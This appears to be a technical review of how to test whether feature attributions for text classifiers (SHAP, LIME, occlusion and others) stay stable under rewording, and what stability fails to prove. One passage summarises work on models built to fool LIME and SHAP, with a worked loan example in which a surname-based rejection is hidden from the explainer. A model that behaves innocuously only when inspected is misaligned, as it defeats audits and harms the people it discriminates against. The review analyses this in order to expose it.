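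The way the program breaks ties could also favour the decoders. If a large model is so confident that removing any single word leaves the probability at 1.000, every word scores zero and the program picks the leftmost as the top word. It does the same for the variant, so the case counts as stable although the attribution contains no information. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often words tied. Their check on cases with an unchanged label doesn't address the problem, because a very confident model would pass it.

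The paper also tested LIME, but only on BERT and 180 cases from SST-2. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for occlusion on the same cases. The paper presents this as evidence that the encoders' instability doesn't come from the choice of explainer. But LIME adds its own sampling error, and an untrained final layer would produce high flip rates with both explainers.

### From flip rates to recommendations

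Zhang and colleagues recommend the 70-billion-parameter model for audits and regulated work, and encoders only where speed matters more than the explanation. They put the cost of the larger decoder at 636 times that of BERT, which is exactly the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, so the figure looks like an estimate rather than a measurement.

They support the recommendation with their own experience. Auditors had objected to the encoders' explanations because correcting a typing error changed the stated reason for flagging a record. This is a good example of a change that matters to users, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

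They also write that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable", and that explanations with a flip rate of 0.470 may not meet this requirement. They don't cite a specific article. A company should read Article 13, on the transparency of high-risk systems, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation of individual decisions, before treating a flip rate as a legal standard.

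### Long prompts and conversations

Large language models often receive inputs much longer than a film review, and long inputs seem to make attribution harder. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests seven popular explainers in a setting based on the "needle in a haystack" task, where one relevant passage is placed in a long irrelevant text. The experimenters know which passage should matter, so they can check whether the explainers give weight to anything else.

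All seven methods consistently assigned noticeable importance to the irrelevant context, and the error grew as the input became longer. The experiment compared attributions with a known answer rather than with each other, so it didn't test stability. But it suggests that when a variant adds an irrelevant sentence, the added words often won't score close to zero, especially in a long prompt.

The same researchers propose a correction that adjusts how the model distributes attention over the input. According to *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, it improves accuracy by 10% to 30% over existing methods and still works on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens (the units a model splits its input into). As with Yin and colleagues' new explainer, these measurements come from the method's inventors.

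*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) studies conversations in which a language model ends up giving unsafe answers. It aims to identify which user messages, and which passages within them, led to the failure. In a test with paraphrases, the researchers reworded every user message, left the model's replies unchanged, and compared the attributions with labels marking the true evidence.

After the paraphrase, the F1 score for whole messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 8.9 to 21.5). The score for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, and the interval for that drop reaches zero. The result therefore depended heavily on the choice of unit, as it did when a synonym split into more subwords.

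The F1 score compares each attribution with the labels, so it can miss instability. If an attribution shifts from one wrong message to another after the paraphrase, the score stays the same. But F1 on the same conversations can fall only if some attributions change, so the drop for whole messages is good evidence that paraphrasing changed the attributions, though it doesn't show what share changed.

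*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* compared attributions with each other and reported a top-5 overlap of 0.86 under paraphrase, close to the 0.85 to 0.89 that Zhang and colleagues found for decoders. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different explainers and many of Zhang and colleagues' edits were deletions and typing errors.

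## Finding whether the model or the explainer caused the change

When an attribution changes after a rewording, the scores alone don't show whether the model or the explainer caused the change, because a model can reach the same label for different reasons. To find out, a tester has to change one thing at a time. After rereading the variant for a bad edit, the tester can run these checks, starting with the ones that take the least work.

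| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explainer on the unchanged text | Repeat runs differ far less than the text and its variant | Sampling error as the main cause, unless the text and its variant share errors |
| Raise the sampling budget | The difference between the text and its variant persists, while repeat runs converge | Sampling error |
| Use a deterministic explainer | The change is still there | Chance |
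| Compare the model's outputs on matching masked texts | The outputs are nearly equal | A change in the model large enough to explain the scores |
| Compare the model's internal representations | The representations are nearly equal | A large change in processing, though not a small one that matters |
| Repeat the test on a model whose rationale is known | The explainer gives the right scores for both texts | Basic errors in the explainer's program or the word matching |

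### Removing chance

In an invented example, a tester uses Kernel SHAP to explain a model's predictions on film reviews. Explanations from two runs on the same review have an average Spearman correlation of 0.85, and explanations of a review and its variant average 0.80. Repeat runs alone fall 0.15 short of perfect agreement and variants fall 0.20 short, so most of the change looks like sampling error.

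The tester then uses about six times as many samples. Repeat runs now agree at 0.97, but variants agree at only 0.81, which is 0.19 below perfect agreement. Sampling error accounts for about 0.03 of that gap, so there is still a real difference to explain.

A rough calculation shows why the first result was misleading. If the errors in two runs are independent, dividing the correlation for variants by the correlation for repeat runs approximately removes the effect of sampling error. This gives 0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94. With more samples, the correlation for repeat runs was 0.97, so the correlation for variants should have risen to about 0.94 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91, but it barely changed.

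The tester may have used the same random seed for each review and its variant, but different seeds for the repeat runs. The two attributions would then have shared much of their sampling error and looked more alike than they were. Increasing the number of samples is therefore worthwhile even when repeat runs seem to explain most of the change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses repeat runs to separate sampling error from differences between models. Using tabular data, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, with a new random reference set each time. They compared the results with attributions for 20 networks trained from different random starting points. Variation between networks was about eight times the variation between repeat runs. One pair of features changed order in 40% of the comparisons between networks but never in the repeat runs. Increasing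 the reference set from 50 to 200 examples cut the noise by a factor of 2.6. The same design works for rewording if the tester keeps the network fixed and varies the text.

For a text of ten words, the tester can remove randomness from the explainer by computing exact SHAP scores from all 1,024 subsets of the words. For longer texts, the tester needs a different deterministic explainer, such as occlusion or integrated gradients, which measures something slightly different from SHAP.

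Occlusion is particularly easy to interpret after a single swap. Masking the swapped word makes the original and the variant identical, so that word's score changes by exactly as much as the model's output on the full text. When "exasperating" replaced "tedious", the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.97, so the word's occlusion score must have fallen by 0.01. If Kernel SHAP changed that word's score by 0.3, the cause would have to be sampling error or changes in the model's outputs on texts with several words missing.

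### What a second explainer can show

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, ran three gradient explainers on the same models and the same pairs of sentences. In one task, the model predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They swapped nouns for others of the same number, which should not affect the answer. For cases where the model was right, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the attributions before and after the swap.

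| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.532 | 0.481 | 0.736 |
| QRNN | 0.226 | 0.166 | 0.448 |
| Transformer | 0.367 | 0.604 | 0.521 |

LSTM and QRNN are older networks that read text word by word, while most current language models are transformers. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the gradients over them.

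Within each row, the model and the sentences are the same, so the differences must come from the explainers. These differences don't show which explainer is wrong, because each explainer measures a different quantity and SmoothGrad also involves randomness. Integrated gradients is the most stable explainer for the LSTM and the QRNN, but SmoothGrad is the most stable for the transformer.

In a second test, Ding and Koehn kept the text the same and replaced the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The correlations were generally lower. This test can't separate the two causes either, because the smaller model may imitate the outputs while relying on different words.

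The stability ranking of models can also depend on the explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how much further training of three image classifiers changed the areas highlighted on chest X-rays. It used only the 2,430 images that all three models classified correctly both before and after the further training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable model, with an overlap of 0.777, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable than InceptionV3, with an overlap of 0.690 compared with 0.643.

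They conclude that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the explainer or show that the result holds for several. This advice also makes sense for text, though their experiment changed the models rather than the inputs. They don't claim that accurate explainers must agree. If two very different explainers both show a change, it is less likely to be caused by a fault found in only one of them. If only one shows it, that explainer may be faulty or may simply be more sensitive to what changed in the model.

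A benchmark of edited examples doesn't by itself show whether the model or the explainer caused a change in the explanation. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had people write and review the edits, such as adding "unfortunately" to a sentence or changing it from passive to active. On four Chinese-language models, attributions from attention weights were more consistent than those from integrated gradients, and the researchers treat this consistency as faithfulness. However, this assumes that the edits leave the model's decision process unchanged, an assumption they say rests on human intuition.

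Their main measure averages the overlap between the two lists' top one, top two, top three words and so on. Two randomly shuffled lists of the same words would score about 0.5. For the largest model, integrated gradients scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on four of the five kinds of question, so these attributions agreed about as well as shuffled lists would. This low agreement could come from the model, the explainer or the way the measure treats replaced words. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents low consistency under edits as a sign of reduced faithfulness, without separating these causes.

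### Comparing the model on the two texts

Once the tester has ruled out chance, they can check SHAP most directly by comparing the model's outputs on matching masked texts. After a single word swap, an exact SHAP score can't change by more than the largest difference between any matching pair of outputs, provided that the filler doesn't depend on the hidden words. If a score changes by 0.2 but the paired outputs never differ by more than 0.05, the explainer's program or the word matching must contain an error. This conclusion requires the outputs for every subset of words. On a long text, the tester sees only a sample of the subsets and may have missed the one where the outputs differ most.

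If the model's outputs differ by, say, 0.35 on one pair of masked texts, the change in the SHAP score may be correct but show little about how the model handles ordinary text. The tester can repeat the comparison with another filler. If the change disappears, the choice of filler probably caused it.

Replacing a word in both texts can provide more evidence. Suppose the explainer gives "clever" a score of 0.5 in a review and 0.1 in its variant. The tester can replace "clever" with "ordinary" in both and measure how far the probability of "positive" falls. If it falls by 0.4 in the original and 0.1 in the variant, the model responds differently to the word in the two texts. If it falls by the same amount in both, the change in score doesn't match how the model behaves on these complete texts.

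A tester with access to the model's internal calculations can also compare the vectors the model produces for the two texts. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in these vectors, or in the model's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. For example, if the attribution changes by 30% and the vectors change by 3%, the ratio is 10. If both change by 30%, the ratio is 1. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), the motivation is that the older ratio, which divides by the change in the input, assumes that the model behaves similarly on similar inputs.

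A high ratio suggests a problem with the explainer but doesn't prove one. A representation consists of hundreds of numbers, and a small change in the few that determine the label can matter more than a large change in the rest, much of which may have no effect on the prediction.

Looking for a pattern across many texts may be more informative. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measure how much the model's internal activations and the attributions differ between the texts in each pair, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences. They compare different texts from a dataset, but a tester could compare originals with their variants. If attributions change most where activations change most, the model is probably responsible for at least some of the instability. If there is no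 relationship, the explainer becomes a more likely cause, although averaging activations over the whole network may hide the changes that matter.

### Models whose rationale is known

An explainer is easier to judge on a model whose correct attributions we already know. The simplest such model is a linear classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word to get the log-odds of "positive". If SHAP is applied to the log-odds and missing words contribute nothing, each word's SHAP score equals its weight.

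Suppose a model adds word weights to compute the log-odds, and the weights are −1.2 for "tedious", −1.0 for "exasperating" and 0.1 for "film". When "exasperating" replaces "tedious", the score in that position should go from −1.2 to −1.0 and no other score should change. If the score for "film" goes from 0.1 to −0.3, the explainer caused that change. This test requires explaining the log-odds, because the model is not additive in probabilities and replacing one word could correctly change the scores of others.

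A check on a linear model can expose errors in the program, the merging of subwords or the word matching, but not sampling error in Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP fits an additive formula, which a linear model follows exactly, so any sufficiently varied sample of subsets gives the correct scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear classifier but not on a small neural network, so a pass on a linear model guarantees little about stability on other models.

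A neural network with a planted cue is a harder test. The tester adds an invented word, such as "blicket", to half the training reviews, then labels those reviews positive and the rest negative, regardless of what the reviewer thought of the film. After training, the tester adds "blicket" to new negative reviews but not to new positive ones. If the model's labels nearly always follow the cue, the model relies on it.

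The tester can then reword the rest of a review that contains "blicket". "Blicket" should remain the highest-scoring word, and if it doesn't, the explainer is the most likely cause. The correct scores of the other words are still unknown, so it is better to measure how often the top word changes than to compare whole rankings.

The tester should also remove the cue from some reviews, which ought to change the attribution. Otherwise an explainer that always highlighted the same position could pass. *FRAME* (2022) evaluates measures of how closely written explanations match labels by using a similar pair of edits, one that keeps the explanation's meaning and one that changes it.

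Ju and colleagues built a two-part model in which an extractor selects words from a review and passes only those words to a classifier. The tester can see which words reach the classifier, so the rationale is partly known even for real reviews. But an explainer can still be correct to give an unselected word a score, because removing that word may change what the extractor selects.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes larger models with a built-in additive structure, including a fixed set of concepts and a fixed baseline for an absent concept. Such models might make more realistic controls, although their parts are concepts rather than words.

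### Changing the outputs instead of the text

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes by keeping the text fixed and adding random noise to the model's output probabilities. They reasoned that this bypasses the model, so a large change in the attribution would suggest that the explainer was the cause. For comparison, they added noise to the word vectors, which affects both the model and the explainer.

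The researchers tested LIME, Kernel Shapley (another name for Kernel SHAP) and Sample Shapley, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. The models were BERT and two older types of network, and the texts were film reviews, sentences from film reviews, news and questions. They used five levels of noise, including none, chosen so that both kinds reduced the models' accuracy by a similar amount. They compared attributions by Kendall's tau and by the overlap of the top five words.

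For all three explainers, both measures stayed the same at every level of noise in the outputs, but agreement fell clearly as noise in the word vectors increased. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

The absence of any change in the first experiment is suspicious. Their description doesn't settle whether every masked version of a text received the same noise or each one received its own. Suppose the noise was the same. If $P_k$ is the probability of label $k$, $e_k$ the noise added to it, and $E$ the sum of the noise over all labels, rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives

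$$\tilde P_k = \frac{P_k + e_k}{1 + E}$$

SHAP uses only differences between outputs, so $e_k$ cancels and every score is divided by $1+E$. The ranking can't change as long as $1+E$ is positive. The same is true of LIME if its linear model includes a constant term. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes an alternative to SHAP, calls a method shift-invariant if adding a constant to all the outputs doesn't change the features' relative importance. If the noise was shared, the experiment confirmed this algebraic property but didn't test how explainers respond to rewording.

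If each masked text received its own noise, the scores should have changed. Tang and colleagues used 200 samples, and their strongest output noise had a standard deviation of 1. If each word is present in about half the samples, and we ignore the rescaling, that noise adds an error of roughly $2/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$ to each score. Most words in a film review have much smaller scores, so their order should have become nearly random. So shared noise seems the more likely explanation.

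### Faults that output noise would miss

Even with separate noise for each masked text, the design would miss several faults in an explainer. The words and masks are the same before and after, so an unsuitable filler would produce the same misleading scores both times. With no words replaced, the design also wouldn't reveal errors caused by synonyms splitting into more subwords or by mismatching words between texts. An explainer that gave every text the same scores would also pass perfectly.

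Sampling error could also go unnoticed. If the explainer uses the same samples in both runs, the error cancels out. If it draws new samples, the error lowers agreement at every noise level, including zero, so a flat line doesn't show that the error is small. Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unedited film reviews and found that this error can be large, even with far more than 200 samples.

The comparison with noisy word vectors doesn't isolate the model's effect either. Noise in the word vectors changes the outputs on different masked texts by different amounts, which shared output noise can't do, even when the two kinds of noise have matching effects on accuracy. When the attributions changed, the model may have been relying on different words, or its outputs may have been erratic on masked texts that an explainer should not have used.

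Tang and colleagues give a second argument for LIME, based on the *condition number* of its calculation. This number limits how much the calculation can magnify a relative error in the outputs, and they treat values below 30 as stable. It was always between 5 and 7 in 500 simulations with 20-word texts and 200 samples, and mostly below 13 for texts of up to 40 words.

These figures are reassuring for short texts, but their film reviews were much longer, at up to 250 words. If each word is present in a random half of the samples, the condition number for $m$ samples and $l$ different words is roughly

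$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{ml}}{\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{l}}$$

This gives 6.5 for 20 words and 11 for 40, close to the simulations. For a review with 150 different words, it gives about 90, three times the limit. LIME programs usually reduce this problem by penalising large scores, but the simulations did not include that penalty. A low condition number also does not indicate how much error comes from sampling different subsets.

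The output-noise experiment adds little support for the conclusion that the model is often the main source of the change, but that conclusion may still be right. Lin and colleagues' limits support it better because they tie the change in exact scores to the change in the model's outputs.

### Do labels and explanations fail together?

Some language models produce a label and then a written explanation of it. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) examined whether the two are connected inside the model. In their *robustness equivalence* test, they add increasing noise to the word vectors and check whether the label and the explanation withstand it equally well. If one remains stable while the other breaks down, they conclude that the two can't be strongly connected.

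Researchers trained T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on three datasets of commonsense questions and sentence pairs. They measured the quality of an explanation by how much it helped a second model find the correct label. On one set of questions, label accuracy and explanation quality both stayed fairly stable until the variance of the noise added to the input reached 15, and both had dropped sharply by 20. The other datasets gave similar results.

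One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. At a variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a valid explanation, though in different words. At 20, it gave no proper answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". Two unconnected parts of a model could also fail together on input this badly damaged, so failing together is only weak evidence that the parts are connected. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient.

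The test only partly works for attributions. If the model's output changes a lot while the attribution stays the same, something is wrong with the attribution. For SHAP, this follows from additivity, provided that the output with every word missing stays the same. But if the attribution changes while the output is stable, the test can't show whether the model or the explainer caused the change.

A tester can locate the change by swapping one word, then two, then three, and recording the attribution and the model's outputs on matching masked texts at each step. If exact SHAP scores change sharply at the second swap, some of those outputs must also change there, and the tester can examine that swap. If the scores change sharply but none of the outputs change much, the error is in the calculation or the word matching.

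## What a stable attribution does not prove

A stability test measures only whether an attribution changes between variants of an input, so an attribution that is wrong in the same way for every variant still passes.

### Misleading attributions that pass

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the *max-sensitivity* of an explainer $\Phi$ at input $x$ as the largest change in its scores when the input moves by at most $r$:

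$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert$$

An explainer that returns the same scores for every input gets the best possible result, a change of zero. This is easy to notice if the explainer gives every word a zero, but harder if it looks up each word in a sentiment dictionary and never runs the model. "Tedious" and "exasperating" have similar ratings, so swapping them barely changes the scores. The highlighting looks sensible to readers, but it would be the same for a classifier that only counts exclamation marks.

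An attribution can also be accurate and stable while the model relies on an irrelevant cue. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", which appeared in the headers. If a tester rewords the body of a post ten times and leaves the header unchanged, a faithful explainer ranks "Posting" first every time. Rewording programs make this more likely when they leave headers, names and numbers unchanged, since irrelevant cues are often found there.

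The hardest case is a model built to deceive the explainer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) build a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves harmlessly on the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use.

In an invented example, a classifier rejects every complete loan application that contains a certain surname, but on masked copies it switches to a harmless rule that ignores surnames. For a 20-word application with that surname, the harmless rule would give a 0.9 probability of approval, but the classifier gives the complete text 0.1. Only that output, out of the $2^{20}$ in the SHAP formula, differs from the harmless rule's, and the formula spreads the difference of −0.8 equally over all 20 words. The surname therefore scores −0.04, the same as "the" or any other word that the harmless rule ignores. Rewording the rest of the application changes neither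 the surname's effect nor its score, so the attribution passes the stability test without revealing that the surname caused the rejection.

### Exact Shapley values can mislead too

SHAP can give a decisive word a score of zero even when nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" for the two-word review "slow, watchable", with a mask replacing each missing word.

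| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 |
| "slow" alone | 0.40 |
| "watchable" alone | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.55 |

"Watchable" keeps the review's label positive, because masking it lowers the probability of that label to 0.40. Masking "slow" has no effect. But adding "watchable" first lowers the probability by 0.15, and adding it after "slow" raises the probability by 0.15, so its SHAP score is zero. Adding "slow" first lowers the probability by 0.30, and adding it second has no effect, so its score is −0.15.

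Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give examples of classifiers for which exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A stability test can't detect this misranking, because if the outputs stay the same when "sluggish" replaces "slow", the scores do too.

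Defenders of SHAP can reply that it answers a different question. Yeh and colleagues give a way to make this precise. Their *infidelity* measure compares the change that an explainer predicts with the change that actually happens. If we remove a random set $R$ of words, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" proves that occlusion minimises infidelity when we remove one word at a time, and that Shapley values minimise it when we remove sets of words drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights. The attribution with the lowest infidelity therefore depends on how we choose the words to remove.

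| Words removed | Actual fall in the output | Fall predicted by SHAP | Fall predicted by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| "watchable" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

Occlusion scores are correct for each single word but not for the pair, while SHAP scores are correct only for the pair. The reply is therefore correct, but it doesn't help a reader who thinks a score of zero means the word made no difference.

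Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers explainers, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a difference in the model's output. The explainers must also be linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models equal the two models' scores added together. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, such explainers can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the output would rise if a feature changed slightly.

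SHAP with a mask can fail in this way partly because its scores depend only on the model's outputs for masked copies of one text. Two classifiers could agree on all four rows of the first table above and still react in opposite ways when "brisk" replaces "slow". The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but not how common they are among the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then testing the model on it directly, which here means running the model on "brisk, watchable".

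### Methods that make attributions more stable

Since stability is easy to measure, researchers have tried to increase it. Some methods change only the reported scores, while others change the model.

| Method | What becomes smoother | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over repeat runs | The report | The original model, more precisely |
| Averaging over neighbouring inputs | The report | A blurred copy of the model |
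| Training for smoothness | The model | The newly trained model |
| Stable attention (SEAT) | The model | The model with new attention weights |
| EnsembleSHAP | The model | A vote over many masked copies |

Averaging over repeat runs cancels out random variation while still estimating the same exact scores, so its only drawback is that it needs more model calls. In *Is Your Explanation Stable?*, Gan, Mao and colleagues (2022) present a related method that works with any explainer. It puts a confidence interval around each score, tests whether a feature's importance is statistically significant, and produces a smoothed attribution. They report much less instability with no loss of faithfulness.

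Averaging over neighbours is riskier. SmoothGrad's average of the gradients at noisy copies $x+z$ of the input is also the gradient of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\nabla f(x+z)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x+z)\bigr]$$

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over nearby inputs. Nobody uses that averaged model to make predictions. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the distortion from explaining a smoother substitute the "explanation gap". *NoiseGrad* (2021) adds noise to the model's weights instead of its input, so its scores describe an average over many similar models.

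Tan and Tian (2023) examine this kind of smoothing in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model already has robust explanations. Blurring any other model makes its explanations strictly more robust, but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explainers and four types of model.

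Yeh and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that a moderate amount of smoothing usually reduced both sensitivity and infidelity. The results differ partly because the two papers measure faithfulness differently. Yeh and colleagues measure how well the scores predict the effect of large changes to the input. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure the distance between the smoothed scores and the original gradient, and prove an upper limit on it that grows in proportion to the noise.

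The same smoothing can make an attribution worse by one of the two measures and better by the other. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each unit of a feature, with the tiny, steep ripple from the earlier example added on top. At a steep point of the ripple, the true gradient is about 64 and SmoothGrad gives about 1, so smoothing has introduced an error of about 63 by Ye and Farnia's measure. But if the feature falls by 0.5, the output falls by about 0.5. The smoothed score predicts this closely, while the true gradient predicts a fall of about 32.

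Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Ye and Farnia let the choice depend on the purpose. They study stability under changes to the training data, which they test on images, and they note that this stability implies nothing about resistance to adversarial changes to the input.

Training a model to be smoother, as Lin and colleagues do with weight decay, avoids the explanation gap because the scores describe the model that makes the predictions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, train a model so that its top features stay on top. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a gradient is completely faithful only where the model has no curvature, so adversarial training, which makes models smoother, can improve faithfulness and stability together. However, a stability test provides less evidence when a model has been trained to have stable explanations,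 because the training may have made the model pass without improving its reasons.

### Stable attention and voting

An attention layer gives each word a weight and bases the prediction on the weighted average of the words' vectors. Many people read the weights as an attribution, but in ordinary models they can change a lot when a synonym replaces a word. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT* (Stable and Explainable Attention), replace them with new weights that meet three conditions:

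- The predictions stay close to those made with the original weights.
- The top words largely overlap with the original top words.
- The prediction changes little when someone adds noise to the new weights.

The model predicts with the new attention weights, so this changes the model as well as the explanation. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced one word of each text with its closest synonym and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical weights) between the weights before and after the replacement. For BERT on film reviews from SST, the divergence fell from 0.315 with ordinary attention to about 0.0000016 with the new weights. The model's F1 score barely changed, from 0.912 to 0.907.

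Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as a prediction that stays the same however much noise is added to the weights, which is an odd requirement for an explanation. If no change to the weights could alter the prediction, the weights would have no influence on it and couldn't explain it. A constant explainer, which gives the same weights for every input, would also produce weights that hardly change when a word is replaced. A removal test on the same data offers some reassurance, because comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497, which a constant explainer would be unlikely to achieve.

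EnsembleSHAP, from Wang and Jia, explains a majority vote over masked copies of a text. If each copy shows a random set $z$ of $k$ of the $d$ words, $h(z)$ is the base model's label for it, and $\hat y$ is the winning label, the score of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\bigr)$$

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. They rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, and they need no extra model calls, because the ensemble has already computed the votes. But they describe the ensemble, so a user who deploys only the base model can't rely on them.

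Part of their stability comes from arithmetic. Swapping one word affects only the sets that contain it. If the text has $d$ words and each set has $k$, the affected sets make up a share of $(k-1)/(d-1)$ of those containing any other given word. In a 20-word text with four words per set, no other word's score can change by more than $\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{3}{19} \approx 0.008$, even if the base model is erratic. The ranking can still change, because no score can exceed 0.05 and many will be close together. This arithmetic is separate from the guarantee about words that an attacker has changed.

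### Hard and soft stability

Papers on certified explanations use "stability" in another sense, so their guarantees are easy to mistake for the kind of stability discussed so far. In Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, an explanation is a selection of features, such as the top quarter by SHAP score. It is stable if the model's prediction from the selected features alone stays the same when we add back any of the other features. Testing this involves neither rewording the input nor computing another attribution.

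In one example, the selected patches of a goldfish photograph were enough for the model to predict "goldfish", but adding one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl". An attribution that selects every feature is always stable because there are no more features to add, but it is useless as an explanation because it doesn't show which ones mattered.

Checking every addition is rarely feasible, so Xue and colleagues guarantee stability only for up to $r$ added features. They replace the model with a smoothed one that averages predictions over random masks, each of which keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$. If the smoothed model's probabilities for the top two labels differ by $g$ given only the selected features, the guarantee covers $g/(2\lambda)$ additions. Even with $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, that is only two features. The guarantee holds for the smoothed model, which becomes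 less accurate with heavier smoothing.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call this requirement *hard stability* and propose *soft stability*, which measures how often the prediction survives. If $\alpha$ is the selection and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every selection that adds at most $r$ features to it, the *stability rate* is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\bigl[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same label}\bigr]$$

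where $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with everything outside the selection masked, and every member of $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is equally likely.

Suppose a classifier labels "never dull, often funny" as positive, and the explanation selects only "funny". With $r = 1$ there are four selections to check.

| Words the model sees | Label |
|---|---|
| funny | Positive |
| never, funny | Positive |
| dull, funny | Negative |
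| often, funny | Positive |

The stability rate is 3/4, so the explanation is not hard stable even for one added word. Setting $r = 2$ adds three more selections. If "dull, often, funny" is the only negative one of the three, the rate is 5/7, or about 0.71.

A tester can estimate the rate for any model from random selections, and needs 738 of them to come within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence. Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability. At the same settings, this takes 59 selections, all of which must leave the label unchanged. But passing shows only that at most 5% of the additions change the label, while the original requirement was that none do.

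An attribution can have high stability in this sense and still change completely when the input is reworded. For example, a review might call a film both "superb" and "terrific", with either word enough for a positive label regardless of the rest of the input. An explainer could select "superb" in the original and "terrific" in a variant. Both selections have a stability rate of 1, although they have no word in common. The rate may also provide little information about the explainer. On image models, Jin and colleagues found the highest rates for LIME and SHAP, but with RoBERTa on tweets the explainers were harder to tell apart.

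### Companion tests

Three further tests can expose most of the faults described above, though no single test exposes them all.

| Fault | Remove the top words | Plant a cue | Change the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores for every text | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Scores from a sentiment dictionary | May pass | Exposed | May pass |
| Model relies on "Posting" | Passes, as the scores are accurate | No help, as the cue is in another model | Exposed, as the prediction stays the same |
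| Model behaves innocuously on masked texts | Exposed if the tester also removes random words | No help, as the cue is in another model | Exposed, as the prediction follows the surname |
| SHAP gives the decisive word zero | Exposed | May pass | May pass |

A removal test deletes the top-scoring words and checks that the output changes more than it does when the same number of random words are deleted. In the loan example, deleting any word, even "the", raises the probability of approval from 0.1 to about 0.9, so the same rise after deleting a top-scoring word doesn't show that the word matters more than the others.

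An explainer can do well on a removal test but badly on a stability test. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, LIME had high comprehensiveness but low stability. A removal test also has to use the model that the explainer describes. Wang and Jia deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores from each SST-2 sentence and counted how often the ensemble's label changed. The rate was 60.5% for EnsembleSHAP, 53.0% for Shapley values and 14.5% for LIME. But they computed the Shapley and LIME scores on the base model to save time, so part of the gap may come from explaining a different model. They give no figure for random deletions.

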